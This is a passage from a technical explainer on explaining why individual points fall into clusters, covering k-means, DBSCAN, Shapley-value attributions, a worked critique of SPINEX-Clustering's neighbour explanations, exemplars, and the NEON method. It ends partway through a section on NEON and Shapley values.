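# Explaining cluster assignments point by point: nearest neighbours, feature contributions and their limits

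## Clustering and the question of why a point is in its cluster

Clustering sorts data into groups, or clusters, whose members resemble each other more than they resemble anything outside the group. It is a form of unsupervised learning, which means that the algorithm receives only measurements, without labelled examples such as messages that people have already marked as spam. Biologists cluster gene expression data, hospitals cluster patients, and insurers cluster claims, often because labelling each record by hand would take too long.

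Clustering gives every data point a group number, called its cluster assignment, but no reason for it. The missing reason matters once somebody acts on the assignment. *Explainable clustering*, a review of the field by Dewoprabowo, Stefanus and Saptawijaya (2025), describes health insurers that use clustering to find false claims and then leave the decision to experts. An expert who cannot see why a claim was put in the suspicious group may turn away a patient who needs treatment.

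### How the algorithms place a point

The best-known method is k-means. Each data point is a list of d numbers, its features, and the user chooses in advance how many clusters there should be. A centroid, the mean of a cluster's points, represents each cluster. The algorithm starts from some initial choice of centroids and then repeats two steps: it assigns every point to the nearest centroid, and it moves every centroid to the mean of the points it has just received. It stops when the assignments settle. "Nearest" refers to squared distance. For each feature, take the difference between the point and the centroid, square it, and add up the squares. If D(k) stands for the squared distance from a point to the centroid of cluster k, the point goes to cluster c when

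D(c) < D(k) for every other cluster k.

The procedure lowers the total squared distance between points and their centroids, but it can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so different starting centroids may give different clusters.

As a running example, suppose k-means has finished with three centroids, A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 10), and consider the point x = (0, 4).

| Centroid | Squared difference, feature 1 | Squared difference, feature 2 | Squared distance from x |
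|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| B (4, 0) | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| C (0, 10) | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The smallest total is 16, so x goes to A. B and C, which x could have joined, are the competing clusters. With two features, anybody can see the reason in the table. If the features were the activity of several thousand genes, each total would have several thousand terms, and the assignment would still depend only on the totals.

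DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) builds clusters without centroids, using a radius and a minimum number of points set by the user. A core point has at least that many points within the radius, counting itself. The algorithm starts a cluster from one core point, adds every core point within its radius, and repeats this from each added point until the cluster stops growing. A border point has too few neighbours to be a core point but lies within the radius of one, and it joins that core point's cluster. The remaining points are noise and belong to no cluster.

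If DBSCAN is run on five points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a radius of 1 and a minimum of three points, the points at 1 and 2 are core points, those at 0 and 3 are border points, and the one at 6 is noise. The points at 0 and 3 share a cluster although they are three radii apart, because a chain of core points connects them. An explanation of a DBSCAN assignment should therefore refer to this chain rather than to the nearest centre, which the algorithm never computes. If a border point is within reach of two clusters, its assignment can depend on the order in which the program visits the points.

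Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until one remains. The user then cuts the tree of merges at some height to get a set of groups. A point's assignment therefore depends on both the sequence of merges and the height of the cut.

All of these methods give each point one cluster or none. Soft assignment gives it a degree of membership in each. Gaussian mixture models do this by fitting several bell-shaped distributions to the data and estimating the probability that each one produced the point. A simpler version, which turns k-means distances into probabilities, uses the formula

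P(c) = exp(−β·D(c)) / Σₖ exp(−β·D(k)),

where the sum runs over all clusters and β, the stiffness, sets how sharply the probabilities favour the nearest centroid. For x and β = 0.1 this gives roughly 75% for A, 15% for B and 10% for C. With β = 0.01 the three come out at 37%, 32% and 31%, and as β grows the formula approaches ordinary k-means. The soft version keeps a piece of information that the group number throws away, namely how close the decision was.

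### Three questions about clusters

"Why these clusters?" can mean several things, and a good answer to one reading may be useless for another.

On one reading, the question is why a single point x is in cluster A. The answer has to involve x's own features and the clusters x was not assigned to.

Some methods describe a cluster as a whole. The textbook chapter *Clustering and the Explanation of Clusters* gives an example in which an analyst picks five of twelve European countries: France, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Four of these are among the five Mediterranean countries in the table. A random pick of five would contain four or more Mediterranean countries only about 4.5% of the time, so "Mediterranean" is a reasonable description of the group. The chapter ranks numerical features by t-statistic, the difference between the group's mean and everyone else's mean relative to the spread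 of the values. Both procedures describe the group, so they can fail to explain an individual member. Croatia is Mediterranean but outside the group, and Portugal is in the group without being Mediterranean, so the label doesn't explain why Portugal is there.

The clusters themselves depend partly on the data and partly on the analyst's choices of the number of clusters, the distance measure, the units of the features and the starting centroids. K-means with three clusters will divide even a uniform, structureless cloud of points into three pieces, and the table of distances for a point in one of those pieces would look as orderly as the one above. An explanation of a single assignment takes the clusters as given, so it can't show whether they reflect real structure in the data. The textbook chapter recommends treating a cluster as a hypothesis that some examples belong together, which the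 analyst still has to explain.

### Explaining afterwards or clustering transparently

There are two broad ways to explain a clustering. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the algorithm has finished and does not change its result. Clustering that is interpretable by design restricts the algorithm to clusters that people can understand, such as the leaves of a small decision tree.

The survey *Interpretable Clustering* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) groups methods by whether interpretability enters before clustering (through the choice of understandable features), during it or after it. The argument for post-hoc methods, which explain clusters after they are formed, is that they only have to match an existing result, while methods that are interpretable by design have to make clusters both readable and good, and these goals often conflict. *Interpretable Clustering via Multi-Polytope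 Machines* (2021) objects that post-hoc methods ignore interpretability when the clusters are created, so an analyst may end up with groups that no short description fits.

Researchers disagree about whether k-means is itself transparent. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *XAI Beyond Classification*, rewrote k-means as a trainable neural network and consider the result transparent by construction, with no need for post-hoc explanation. Dewoprabowo and colleagues object that such a network is only as interpretable as k-means, which does not show which features brought a point into its cluster. The objection seems right for data with many features. Knowing that each point joins the cluster with the nearest centroid provides some transparency, but that rule is the same for every point, and the person with the rejected claim wants to know why their claim was put in its cluster.

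Some post-hoc methods explain the clustering directly. Others train a surrogate model, a second model that reproduces the cluster assignments, and explain that instead. Using a surrogate can make an explanation less faithful, meaning that it reflects what the clustering did less well, because a surrogate that agrees with the clustering on 95% of the points can still assign them in a different way.

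### Neighbours, contributions and the Shapley value

A neighbour explanation, one of two forms of explanation for a single point that recur throughout the literature, shows the data points most similar to the one in question. A patient, for example, is in the group because she resembles these other patients. *SPINEX-Clustering* (Naser and Naser, 2024) lists five such points by default. Neighbour explanations are appealing, especially for images, which people can compare at a glance, but a list of similar cases doesn't show what they have in common. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) make this complaint about prototypes, the typical examples that analysts often display for each cluster, because a prototype doesn't indicate which features made it typical.

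Feature contributions are numbers, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature counted towards a point's cluster assignment. Nearest-neighbour and feature-contribution explanations both exist for classifiers, which have a predicted label to explain. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022) contains versions of both for models that don't predict labels.

For k-means the simplest contribution score follows directly from the assignment rule. Call it nearest-centroid analysis. Take the point's own centroid and the nearest competing one, and for each feature subtract the squared difference to the former from the squared difference to the latter:

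contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − competing centroidᵢ)² − (xᵢ − own centroidᵢ)².

In the running example, the nearest competing centroid is B. Feature 1 contributes 16 − 0 = 16 and feature 2 contributes 16 − 16 = 0, which add up to A's full margin over B, 32 − 16 = 16. Feature 2 contributes nothing even though it is the only feature on which x differs from A's centroid. On that feature x is exactly as far from B's centroid as from A's, so it favours neither.

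The same calculation against C gives (0, 20), so feature 2 gets all the credit instead of feature 1. Nearest-centroid analysis ignores C because its centroid is slightly farther from x than B's, with a squared distance of 36 against 32. A small move can reverse that order. At (0, 4.1) the contributions are still (16, 0), but at (0, 4.3) C is the nearest competitor and they become (0, 14), although x is still in A. Changing units can have the same effect. If every value of feature 2 is halved, including those of the centroids, C again becomes the nearest competitor and feature 2 gets all the credit. The score is an exact explanation of why x is in A rather than B, which is a narrower question than why x is in A.

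A more general way to divide credit comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should share a joint payoff when each combination of members would have earned a different amount. For explanations, the features are the team members and the payoff is the score to explain. Let N be the set of all d features, S a subset of them, and v(S) the score when only the features in S are present, with v = 0 when none are. The Shapley value of feature i is

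φᵢ(v) = Σ ( |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if all d features arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is the average amount that a feature adds on arrival, taken over all possible orders.

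Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole payoff; two features that always add the same amount get the same share; a feature that never adds anything gets nothing; and when two games are added together, a feature's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two. An exact answer needs the score of all 2^d subsets of the d features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider this generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, so in practice programs sample random orders of the features.

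The formula doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be absent, and a k-means model needs a number for every feature. The usual solution is a reference point, an input whose values stand in for the missing features. The choice of reference point matters a great deal, as the running example shows. The score here is the margin of A over its nearest competitor, which is 16 at x. The first reference point is the midpoint between A and B, (2, 0), where the margin is 0. Replacing its feature 1 with x's value gives (0, 0) and raises the margin to 16. Replacing only feature 2 gives (2, 4), which is equally far from A and B, so the margin stays at 0. Feature 1 adds 16 whichever feature is replaced first, so the Shapley values are (16, 0), the same as in nearest-centroid analysis.

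Starting instead from (2, 5), which is equally far from all three centroids, the margin is again 0. Changing only feature 1 gives (0, 5), which is equally far from A and C, so the margin stays at 0. Changing only feature 2 gives (2, 4), which is equally far from A and B, so the margin is also 0. Changing both raises it to 16. The feature changed last is therefore credited with the full 16, and each feature is last in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are (8, 8).

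Both answers are correct. Using the midpoint as the reference compares A with B. Using (2, 5) compares A with both B and C, so the first feature is needed to separate x from B and the second to separate it from C. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two features, evaluated at the input (1, 1). A reference of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly between the features, while a reference of (1, 0) gives all of it to the second. They conclude that a contribution is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it, and that authors should report those assumptions. For cluster assignments, this means reporting the reference point with the contributions, because it determines which clusters are being compared.

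### When the question arose and how reviews sort the answers

Explanations of why a single point sits in its cluster existed before 2019. Analysts had long trained a readable classifier on the cluster labels, a practice for which *Interpretable Clustering via Multi-Polytope Machines* cites work from 1999. Hu and colleagues also list a 2017 method by De Koninck, De Weerdt and vanden Broucke that extracts short rules for each record of a business process. Kauffmann and colleagues' claim, in the June 2019 first version of their paper, to have made the "first ever attempt to systematically and comprehensively obtain such explanations" was therefore somewhat too broad. Their new contribution was a general procedure that used the clustering model itself, without a surrogate model, to compute how much each input feature contributed to an assignment. It covered k-means and its relatives, and they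 left DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering for later.

Current reviews mostly sort methods by the form of the explanation. Hu and colleagues group methods by whether they apply before, during or after clustering, and also by the readable model they use, which can be decision trees, rules, prototypes, or convex regions with flat boundaries. They match explanations of single points to "local" explanations in supervised learning, and explanations of whole clusters to "global" ones. Dewoprabowo and colleagues use five categories: trees, partitions of the input space, explanations through the algorithm's own steps, feature importance, and methods that borrow explanation tools from supervised learning.

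Their tables also mark each method as local, global or both. Of 32 entries, 25 are global only, five are both, and two are local only, including the method of Kauffmann and colleagues. Dewoprabowo and colleagues observe that existing tree methods tend to present the whole tree, although the path from the root to a leaf should be able to explain why a single point is in its cluster.

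## SPINEX-Clustering: listing each point's neighbours and feature differences

SPINEX-Clustering, which Naser and Naser released in July 2024, can return neighbour explanations along with the cluster labels. The explanation for a given point lists the five points most similar to it and the difference on every feature. SPINEX stands for "Similarity-based Predictions with Explainable Neighbors Exploration", and the same family includes algorithms for regression, classification, anomaly detection and time series. The preprint includes the main part of the program, so readers can compare the description of the explanations with what the code computes.

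### How SPINEX forms its clusters

SPINEX starts from a table that holds the similarity of every pair of points. It builds this table four times, with a different measure each time:

- Pearson correlation treats each point's feature values as a series of numbers and measures how closely two series rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. The overall level and scale of the values make no difference.
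- Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of values.
- The kernel measure is exp(−‖x − y‖²), where ‖x − y‖² is the squared distance between the points. It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
- Cosine similarity treats each point as an arrow from the origin and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which ignores their lengths.

For each table, the program then sets a threshold equal to the median similarity plus the standard deviation of the values above the median. Each point starts as its own cluster. The program merges pairs of clusters whenever the average similarity between their members exceeds the threshold, and repeats this until no pair qualifies. This resembles agglomerative clustering, except that any pair above the threshold can merge, not only the most similar one. If the user asks for a fixed number of clusters, the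 program uses ordinary agglomerative clustering instead, measuring the similarity of two clusters by their least similar pair of members, one from each cluster.

This produces four candidate clusterings, one per similarity measure. SPINEX scores each with a weighted sum of quality measures and keeps the best. The default quality measures don't need known labels. One of them is the silhouette, which for a single point is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the point's mean distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its mean distance to the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 mean the point sits well inside its cluster. If the user supplies known labels, the score can also reward agreement with them. The similarity measure that scores best depends on the data, and the program records it in a log.

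### The two outputs for each point

The neighbour analysis is off by default. When a user turns it on, the program goes through these steps for every point:

1. It takes the similarities between this point and all the points in the data, using the first measure on its list. That is Pearson correlation unless the user has changed the list.
2. It sorts them from most to least similar, drops the top entry on the assumption that this is the point itself, and keeps the next five.
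3. For each of the five neighbours and each feature, it subtracts one value from the other and drops the sign.

If (0, 3) is among the neighbours of x = (0, 4) from the running example, the output for that neighbour is a difference of 0 in feature 1 and 1 in feature 2. Naser and Naser call these numbers the features' contributions to the similarity.

A separate option produces the same differences between each point and every other point in the data. On the largest dataset in the paper's benchmark, with 53,940 diamonds and seven features, this would produce about 20 billion numbers, so in practice a person could read only the list of five neighbours.

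### How the clusters and the explanations did in tests

Naser and Naser compared SPINEX's clusters with those of 13 other algorithms on 51 datasets, 33 synthetic and 18 real. They ran SPINEX in eleven configurations and ranked every configuration and algorithm by the average of six quality measures. On the synthetic data, HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that handles clusters of different densities better, came first with 0.535. Four SPINEX variants tied for second with 0.4840, just ahead of k-means with 0.4838. All four use principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted combinations that keep most of the variation. Plain SPINEX came last, with 0.354.

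On the real data, Birch led with 0.532, and the best SPINEX variant, again with PCA, was fourth with 0.472, about 0.001 behind second place. Plain SPINEX scored 0.326 and beat only HDBSCAN, OPTICS and DBSCAN. The other algorithms ran with their default settings, which badly hurt some of their scores. DBSCAN scored the same on the real data as an algorithm that gives every point the same label, probably due more to its default radius than to the algorithm itself. The benchmark supports only the conclusion that SPINEX with PCA is competitive with untuned standard algorithms.

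None of this tests the explanations. The only evidence for them is a demonstration on the Moons dataset, which has 200 points with two features that form two interleaved half circles. A figure shows the neighbours of observation 0 twice, once with all four similarity measures and once with cosine similarity alone. The neighbours differ, which Naser and Naser present as the program adapting to the chosen measure. It also means that one point can have several different neighbour explanations, and the demonstration gives no way to tell which of them reflects the clustering. Naser and Naser did not compare the lists with another explanation method or ask users whether the lists helped.

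### What the code computes for the running example

The running example is small enough that we can work through the code by hand. Suppose the data are x = (0, 4) and the five points below, with the same k-means centroids A, B and C as before.

| Point | Cluster | Correlation with x | Cosine with x | Squared distance from x | Differences in the SPINEX output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | A | +1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
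| (1, 1) | A | undefined | 0.71 | 10 | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0) | A | −1 | 0 | 17 | (1, 4) |
| (0, 9) | C | +1 | 1 | 25 | (0, 5) |
| (5, 6) | B | +1 | 0.77 | 29 | (5, 2) |

Squared distance, which k-means uses, ranks the three members of A first. Correlation ranks a member of C and a member of B equal to (0, 3), and ranks (1, 0), which is in the same cluster as x, last.

The reason is that correlation has almost nothing to work with when there are only two features. To correlate two points, the formula first subtracts from each point its own mean. A point (p, q) becomes (d, −d), where d is half of p − q. The correlation of (d, −d) with (e, −e) is

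2de / (√(2d²) · √(2e²)) = de / |de|,

which is +1 if d and e have the same sign and −1 if they don't. All that survives is whether feature 1 is larger or smaller than feature 2. For x, (0, 3) and (0, 9) it is smaller, so x has a correlation of exactly +1 with both, although one is five times as far away as the other. If a point's two features are equal, as in (1, 1), d is zero and the correlation is undefined.

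Ties and undefined values then distort the ranking. NumPy, the numerical library the code uses, sorts undefined values to the end, and SPINEX reverses the order to put the most similar points first. So (1, 1) comes first in x's list, and the program drops it as if it were x itself. The five remaining "neighbours" are (0, 3), (0, 9), (5, 6), (1, 0) and x.

This affects the Moons demonstration, which also has two features. The neighbour analysis uses only the first measure on the list, so the panel with "all" four measures shows neighbours by Pearson correlation alone. About half of the 200 points have a correlation of +1 with observation 0, so rounding and the sorting routine's tie-breaking determine which five appear. The cosine panel at least reflects each point's direction from the origin, which varies across the points.

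Correlation also works poorly for clustering such data. At least half of the entries in the table are +1, because every point correlates perfectly with itself and with all the points on its side. Unless the two sides have exactly the same number of points, the median is therefore +1. No value lies above the median, so the program uses the largest value, which is also +1, as the threshold. Two clusters merge only if their average similarity is higher than the threshold, so none merge except through rounding errors.

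When SPINEX uses Spearman correlation, it calls a SciPy function that compares columns by default. The columns here are features, so the resulting table holds similarities between features instead of points. With two features, the table shrinks to a single number, and the program puts every point into one cluster.

### Neighbours and clusters that come from different calculations

With more features, correlation becomes a reasonable measure and most of the ties disappear. The larger problem is that the neighbour list and the clusters can still come from different calculations. Even if the kernel measure produced the winning clustering, the program uses correlation to find neighbours. The mismatch is greater in the PCA variants, which did best in the benchmark, because the program standardises the features and applies PCA before it forms clusters but looks for neighbours using the original,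 unscaled features. A user can avoid the mismatch by listing a single measure and leaving PCA off, but this rules out the configurations that ranked highest.

The explanation does not use the cluster labels. Naser and Naser write that their figure shows "the contribution of each of the two features to the selected cluster". But the functions that compute the neighbours and the differences take only the data and the point's index, so their output would be the same if x were in B or C. A list of neighbours can support an assignment only if the reader knows which clusters the neighbours are in, and with SPINEX the reader has to look that up.

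Adding the labels would be easy, but the result would sometimes be awkward. The border between A and C is at 5 on feature 2, so a point at (0, 4.9) is in A while a neighbour at (0, 5.1) is in C. K-means compares points only with centroids, and near a border the closest neighbour is often on the other side. The silhouette, which SPINEX already computes when it chooses among clusterings, would be a better summary for x. In the table above, x's mean distance to the other members of A is about 2.8, and its distance to the nearest other cluster, here the single point (0, 9), is 5. That gives a silhouette of about 0.45, so x is clearly closer to its own cluster, though not deep inside it. Neighbours come closest to explaining the actual reason for an assignment in DBSCAN, which builds its clusters from chains of nearby points.

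### What a "contribution" means here

In SPINEX, a large feature contribution means that the two points differ on that feature. If one feature has a contribution of 4 and another has 0, the second did more to make the points similar, though readers may assume the first did.

The differences also don't add up to the similarity they are supposed to explain. The points (0, 3) and (0, 9) both have a correlation of 1 with x, but the differences total 1 for one and 5 for the other. Summed over all features, the absolute differences give the Manhattan distance, but SPINEX doesn't use that distance to find neighbours or form clusters.

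The contributions also depend on each feature's units. Two diamonds that differ by one carat and 50 dollars get a contribution of 1 for weight and 50 for price, although one carat is a huge difference and 50 dollars is a small one. Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation would fix this.

### Later versions

Naser and Naser posted the preprint's only version on 9 July 2024. The computer science bibliography dblp lists an article with the same title in *Cluster Computing* for 2025 on its *M. Z. Naser* page. The preprint gives the code's location as "[to be added]". Version 0.2 of a SPINEX package is on PyPI, the public index of Python software, but its description refers to the 2023 paper on regression and classification and doesn't mention clustering. The problems above therefore apply to the code as printed in the preprint.

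### Decompositions that add up

Some similarity and distance measures split exactly into one share per feature. Squared distance is the simplest case because it is a sum of one squared difference per feature. Between x and (0, 9), the shares are 0 and 25, which add up to the squared distance of 25. A large share still marks a difference, but here the name fits because the total is a distance. The kernel measure in SPINEX splits the same way after a logarithm, because −ln of the kernel similarity is the squared distance. Nearest-centroid analysis compares a point's own centroid with the nearest competing centroid by subtracting one such decomposition from the other.

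The same subtraction can explain why one point is a nearer neighbour than another. The squared distance from x is 1 to (0, 3) and 17 to (1, 0), a difference of 16. Feature 1 contributes 1 − 0 = 1 to that difference and feature 2 contributes 16 − 1 = 15, so (0, 3) is nearer mainly because it is closer to x on feature 2.

Cosine similarity also splits exactly:

cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Here a large share does mean that the feature makes the points similar, and a negative share means that it pulls them apart. Take the points (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), each of length 3. The features contribute 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, for a total of 8/9. Feature 3, on which both points have a high value, gets half of the credit. SPINEX would report differences of 1, 1 and 0 for the same pair, so the feature that matters most for the cosine would get a zero.

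The cosine decomposition ignores shared zeros. If two patients both lack a symptom, recorded as 0, that feature adds nothing to their cosine similarity, however informative the shared absence may be. Squared distance treats a shared zero like any other shared value.

Correlation is the cosine after subtracting each point's own mean, so the same formula splits it into feature shares. With two features, correlation can only be 1 or −1, and the shares are always ½ and ½, or −½ and −½, so even an exact decomposition gives no information.

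These formulas work because each feature adds its own term to the total. When a neural network computes the similarity, the features interact, and methods such as BiLRP attribute the similarity to pairs of features, one from each input.

### Exemplars

A program can also choose a few members of a cluster, called exemplars, to represent all of it. To explain why x is in A, it shows the exemplar of A closest to x. A person who learns a handful of exemplars can understand many assignments, whereas SPINEX gives them a new list to read for each point.

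Some algorithms choose exemplars as part of the clustering. K-medoids works like k-means but uses an actual data point, the medoid, as the centre of each cluster. Affinity propagation, another algorithm in the SPINEX benchmark, doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. For every point and candidate exemplar, it keeps one number for how well the candidate suits the point and another for how appropriate it would be for the point to choose that candidate, and it updates both until the choice of exemplars settles. Explaining a k-medoids assignment by the medoids is faithful because the algorithm places each point by its distance to them. In k-means, a nearby exemplar only illustrates the assignment, because the algorithm places points by their distance to centroids, which may not resemble any real point.

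One exemplar is often too few for a large or irregular cluster, so we can require every member to lie within a chosen distance of at least one exemplar. In the running example, cluster A has four members: x, (0, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 0). With a distance of 3.2, (0, 3) alone covers all of them. With a distance of 1.5, the cluster needs two exemplars, such as (0, 3) for the upper pair and (1, 1) for the lower pair. A shorter distance means that each point resembles its exemplar more closely, but the reader may have more exemplars to look at. Davidson and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Clustering via Exemplars*, proved that finding a small set of exemplars is computationally intractable even for a single cluster, so they developed approximation algorithms with guarantees on the number of exemplars.

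An exemplar alone doesn't show which features matter, a weakness Kauffmann and colleagues pointed out in prototypes. An additive decomposition can show this. The Python package cluster-explain provides one for k-medoids, computing a relevance score for every point and feature from the distances on single features. One of its variants finds the "next best" cluster separately for each feature, which can give misleading scores. Suppose A, B and C were medoids. On feature 1 the next best cluster for x is C, which ties with A at a squared difference of 0. On feature 2 it is B, which ties with A at 16. If the relevance is the gap between A and the next best cluster, both features of x score zero, although A's total is at least 16 lower than any other medoid's. Using the same competitor for all features avoids this, because the gaps then add up to the difference between that competitor's total and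 A's.

### Neighbours in high dimensions

Listing nearest neighbours also relies on the nearest points being noticeably nearer than the rest. This can fail when there are many features, a problem known as distance concentration. Suppose every feature is independent noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The squared distance between two points then has an average of 2d, where d is the number of features, and a standard deviation of √(8d). With two features, the average and standard deviation are both 4, so some points are several times as far away as others. With 10,000 features, the average is 20,000 and the standard deviation is only 283, so nearly all squared distances are within about 4% of the average.

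If the data contains two real clusters that differ by 3 units on one feature only, the average squared distance is 9 higher between points from different clusters than between points from the same cluster. With two features that is a large difference, 13 against 4. With 1,000 features the averages are 2,009 and 2,000, and the standard deviation is 89, so a point's five nearest neighbours will come from both clusters, only slightly more often from its own. The program would still list five neighbours, and the list would look no different from a meaningful one.

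This problem comes from having many irrelevant features, not from the number of features alone. If the two clusters differed by 3 units on all 1,000 features, the gap would be 9,000, about a hundred standard deviations, and the neighbours would be reliable. A simple safeguard is to report how much closer the listed neighbours are than a typical point. Another is to compare two points by how many nearest neighbours they share, which often separates clusters better than raw distance does.

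When the data have more than 100 features, SPINEX uses PCA to reduce them to 100 components. This can remove some noise, but it happens before the neighbour analysis, so the "features" in the explanation are principal components. In the benchmark this affects one dataset, the Olivetti face images, which have 4,096 pixels each. For these images, a difference on "Feature_0" is a difference on a weighted mixture of all the pixels. The program doesn't keep the weights, so a user who wants to know which part of the face made two pictures differ would have to run the PCA again.

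## Rewriting k-means as a neural network to credit each feature

NEON (neuralization-propagation) divides the credit for an assignment among all the competing clusters. Its explanation therefore doesn't change abruptly when a different competitor becomes the nearest, as an explanation from nearest-centroid analysis can. Kauffmann and colleagues proposed the method in 2019 and published a revised version in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2022.

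NEON has two steps, neuralization and propagation. Neuralization rewrites the finished clustering as a small neural network, taking the weights directly from the centroids without any training. The network therefore makes the same assignments as k-means on every possible input, which a surrogate model may not. Propagation then passes the network's output backwards through its layers until every feature has a share of it.

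### K-means in two layers

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. In a linear layer, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In a pooling layer, each neuron combines several inputs without weights, for example by outputting the smallest.

K-means puts x in cluster c if D(k) − D(c) is positive for every competing cluster k. Let μ(k) be the centroid of cluster k. Expanding the two squared distances gives

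D(k) − D(c) = (‖x‖² − 2μ(k)·x + ‖μ(k)‖²) − (‖x‖² − 2μ(c)·x + ‖μ(c)‖²),

where the dot means multiplying two points feature by feature and adding up the products. The two ‖x‖² terms cancel. The rest contains no squares of x, so a linear neuron can compute it:

h(k) = w(k)·x + b(k), with w(k) = 2(μ(c) − μ(k)) and b(k) = ‖μ(k)‖² − ‖μ(c)‖².

The first layer has one such neuron for each competing cluster. The second layer takes the smallest of their outputs:

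f(c) = min h(k), over all clusters k other than c.

If f(c) is positive, x is closer to the centroid of c than to any other centroid, so k-means assigns x to c. f(c) is the margin over the nearest other centroid.

For x = (0, 4) and cluster A, the weights for B are (−8, 0) and the bias is 16, so h(B) = 16. The weights for C are (0, −20) and the bias is 100, so h(C) = −80 + 100 = 20. The minimum is f(A) = 16, which matches the margin from the table of squared distances.

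The 2019 version of Kauffmann and colleagues' method used a soft minimum in the second layer, so f(c) was the logarithm of P(c)/(1 − P(c)), where P(c) is the soft assignment probability. This score is negative whenever P(c) is below 50%, even if c is the most likely cluster. With a stiffness of 0.01, x has a 37% probability of being in A, and the score is −0.51. The method would have divided this negative total among the features of x, even though k-means puts x in A. The journal version uses a hard minimum, which is positive for every point in the cluster.

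### Two rules for passing the score back

Bach and colleagues developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to explain image classifiers. LRP treats the network's output as an amount of "relevance" and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each neuron, it divides the relevance among the inputs according to how much each contributed to the neuron's value. If two inputs added 3 and 1 to a neuron whose relevance is 8, they receive 6 and 2. The amounts that reach the input layer are the feature contributions.

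Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, point out that LRP needs only one backward pass, which makes it fast enough for large datasets. Researchers have used it to find "Clever Hans" effects, in which a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Users choose an LRP rule for each type of layer, so how well a method based on LRP works depends on whether those rules suit the model.

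NEON has one rule for each of its two layers. The first rule divides f(c) among the competing clusters:

R(k) = f(c) · exp(−β·h(k)) / Σⱼ exp(−β·h(j)),

where the sum runs over the competing clusters. The formula resembles the one for soft assignment, but it uses the margins h in place of the distances. The closest competitors get the largest shares. With β = 0 all competitors get the same share, and as β grows the nearest one gets everything. Kauffmann and colleagues set β to 1 divided by the average of f over the whole dataset, so that a typical margin gives an exponent of −1.

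The second rule divides each R(k) among the features. It uses the midpoint between the two centroids, m(k) = (μ(c) + μ(k))/2, as the reference point:

Rᵢ = Σₖ R(k) · (xᵢ − mᵢ(k))·wᵢ(k) / Σⱼ (xⱼ − mⱼ(k))·wⱼ(k).

The midpoint lies on the boundary between the two clusters, where h(k) is 0, so the sum in the denominator is exactly h(k). Multiplying out the numerator gives a familiar expression:

(xᵢ − mᵢ(k))·wᵢ(k) = (xᵢ − μᵢ(k))² − (xᵢ − μᵢ(c))².

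This is the score from nearest-centroid analysis, with cluster k as the competitor. NEON is therefore a weighted sum of centroid comparisons, one for each competing cluster, with weights R(k)/h(k). For a point inside its cluster, h(k) is never smaller than f(c), so no weight can exceed 1, even near a boundary.

### The running example

With β = 1/16, the exponents for B and C are −1 and −1.25, which give shares of 0.56 and 0.44.

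| Competing cluster | h | Share | R | Midpoint with A | To feature 1 | To feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 16 | 0.56 | 9.0 | (2, 0) | 9.0 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0.44 | 7.0 | (0, 5) | 0 | 7.0 |
| Total | | 1 | 16 | | 9.0 | 7.0 |

NEON gives contributions of about (9.0, 7.0), while nearest-centroid analysis gives (16, 0). Both add up to 16, but NEON also includes the comparison with C, at nearly the same weight as the one with B, because 20 is not much larger than 16. NEON's contributions better answer the general question of why x is in A, since x would also leave A if feature 2 rose above 5.

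NEON's contributions also change smoothly. They are (8.5, 7.5) at (0, 4.1) and (6.6, 7.4) at (0, 4.3), where nearest-centroid analysis already gives all the credit to feature 2.

The choice of β affects the contributions, but only slightly within a reasonable range. The heuristic gives β = 1/16 when the average margin in the data is 16. For the six points in the SPINEX example, the average is 22, so β would be 1/22 and the contributions would be (8.7, 7.3). With β = 1, they would be (15.7, 0.3), close to the nearest-centroid result. Because β depends on the average margin, adding points far from x can slightly change the explanation of x, even if the centroids don't move.

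A less obvious problem is that h(k) equals the distance from x to the boundary with cluster k multiplied by twice the distance between the two centroids, so a closer boundary can have a larger h(k). Here x is 2 units from the boundary with B and 1 unit from the boundary with C, but B's centroid is 4 units from A's and C's is 10. This makes h(C) larger than h(B), so NEON gives B more weight. Dividing each h(k) by twice the distance between the centroids would make the shares follow the distances to the boundaries, but the total would no longer be the k-means margin.

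### Conservation and Shapley values

The contributions always add up to f(c), a property called conservation. They stay the same if every point and centroid moves by the same amount, but they change with the units of the features. Halving every value of feature 2 while keeping β at 1/16 changes the contributions for x to (1.7, 3.3), which total 5.

Kauffmann and colleagues proved that NEON's contributions are Shapley values in two special cases. The first is a clustering with only two clusters. Each cluster then has one competitor, so f(c) is a linear function of the features. In a linear function, replacing a feature's reference value with its actual value changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are, so averaging over all the orders in which features can be replaced changes nothing. The reference point for these Shapley values is the midpoint.

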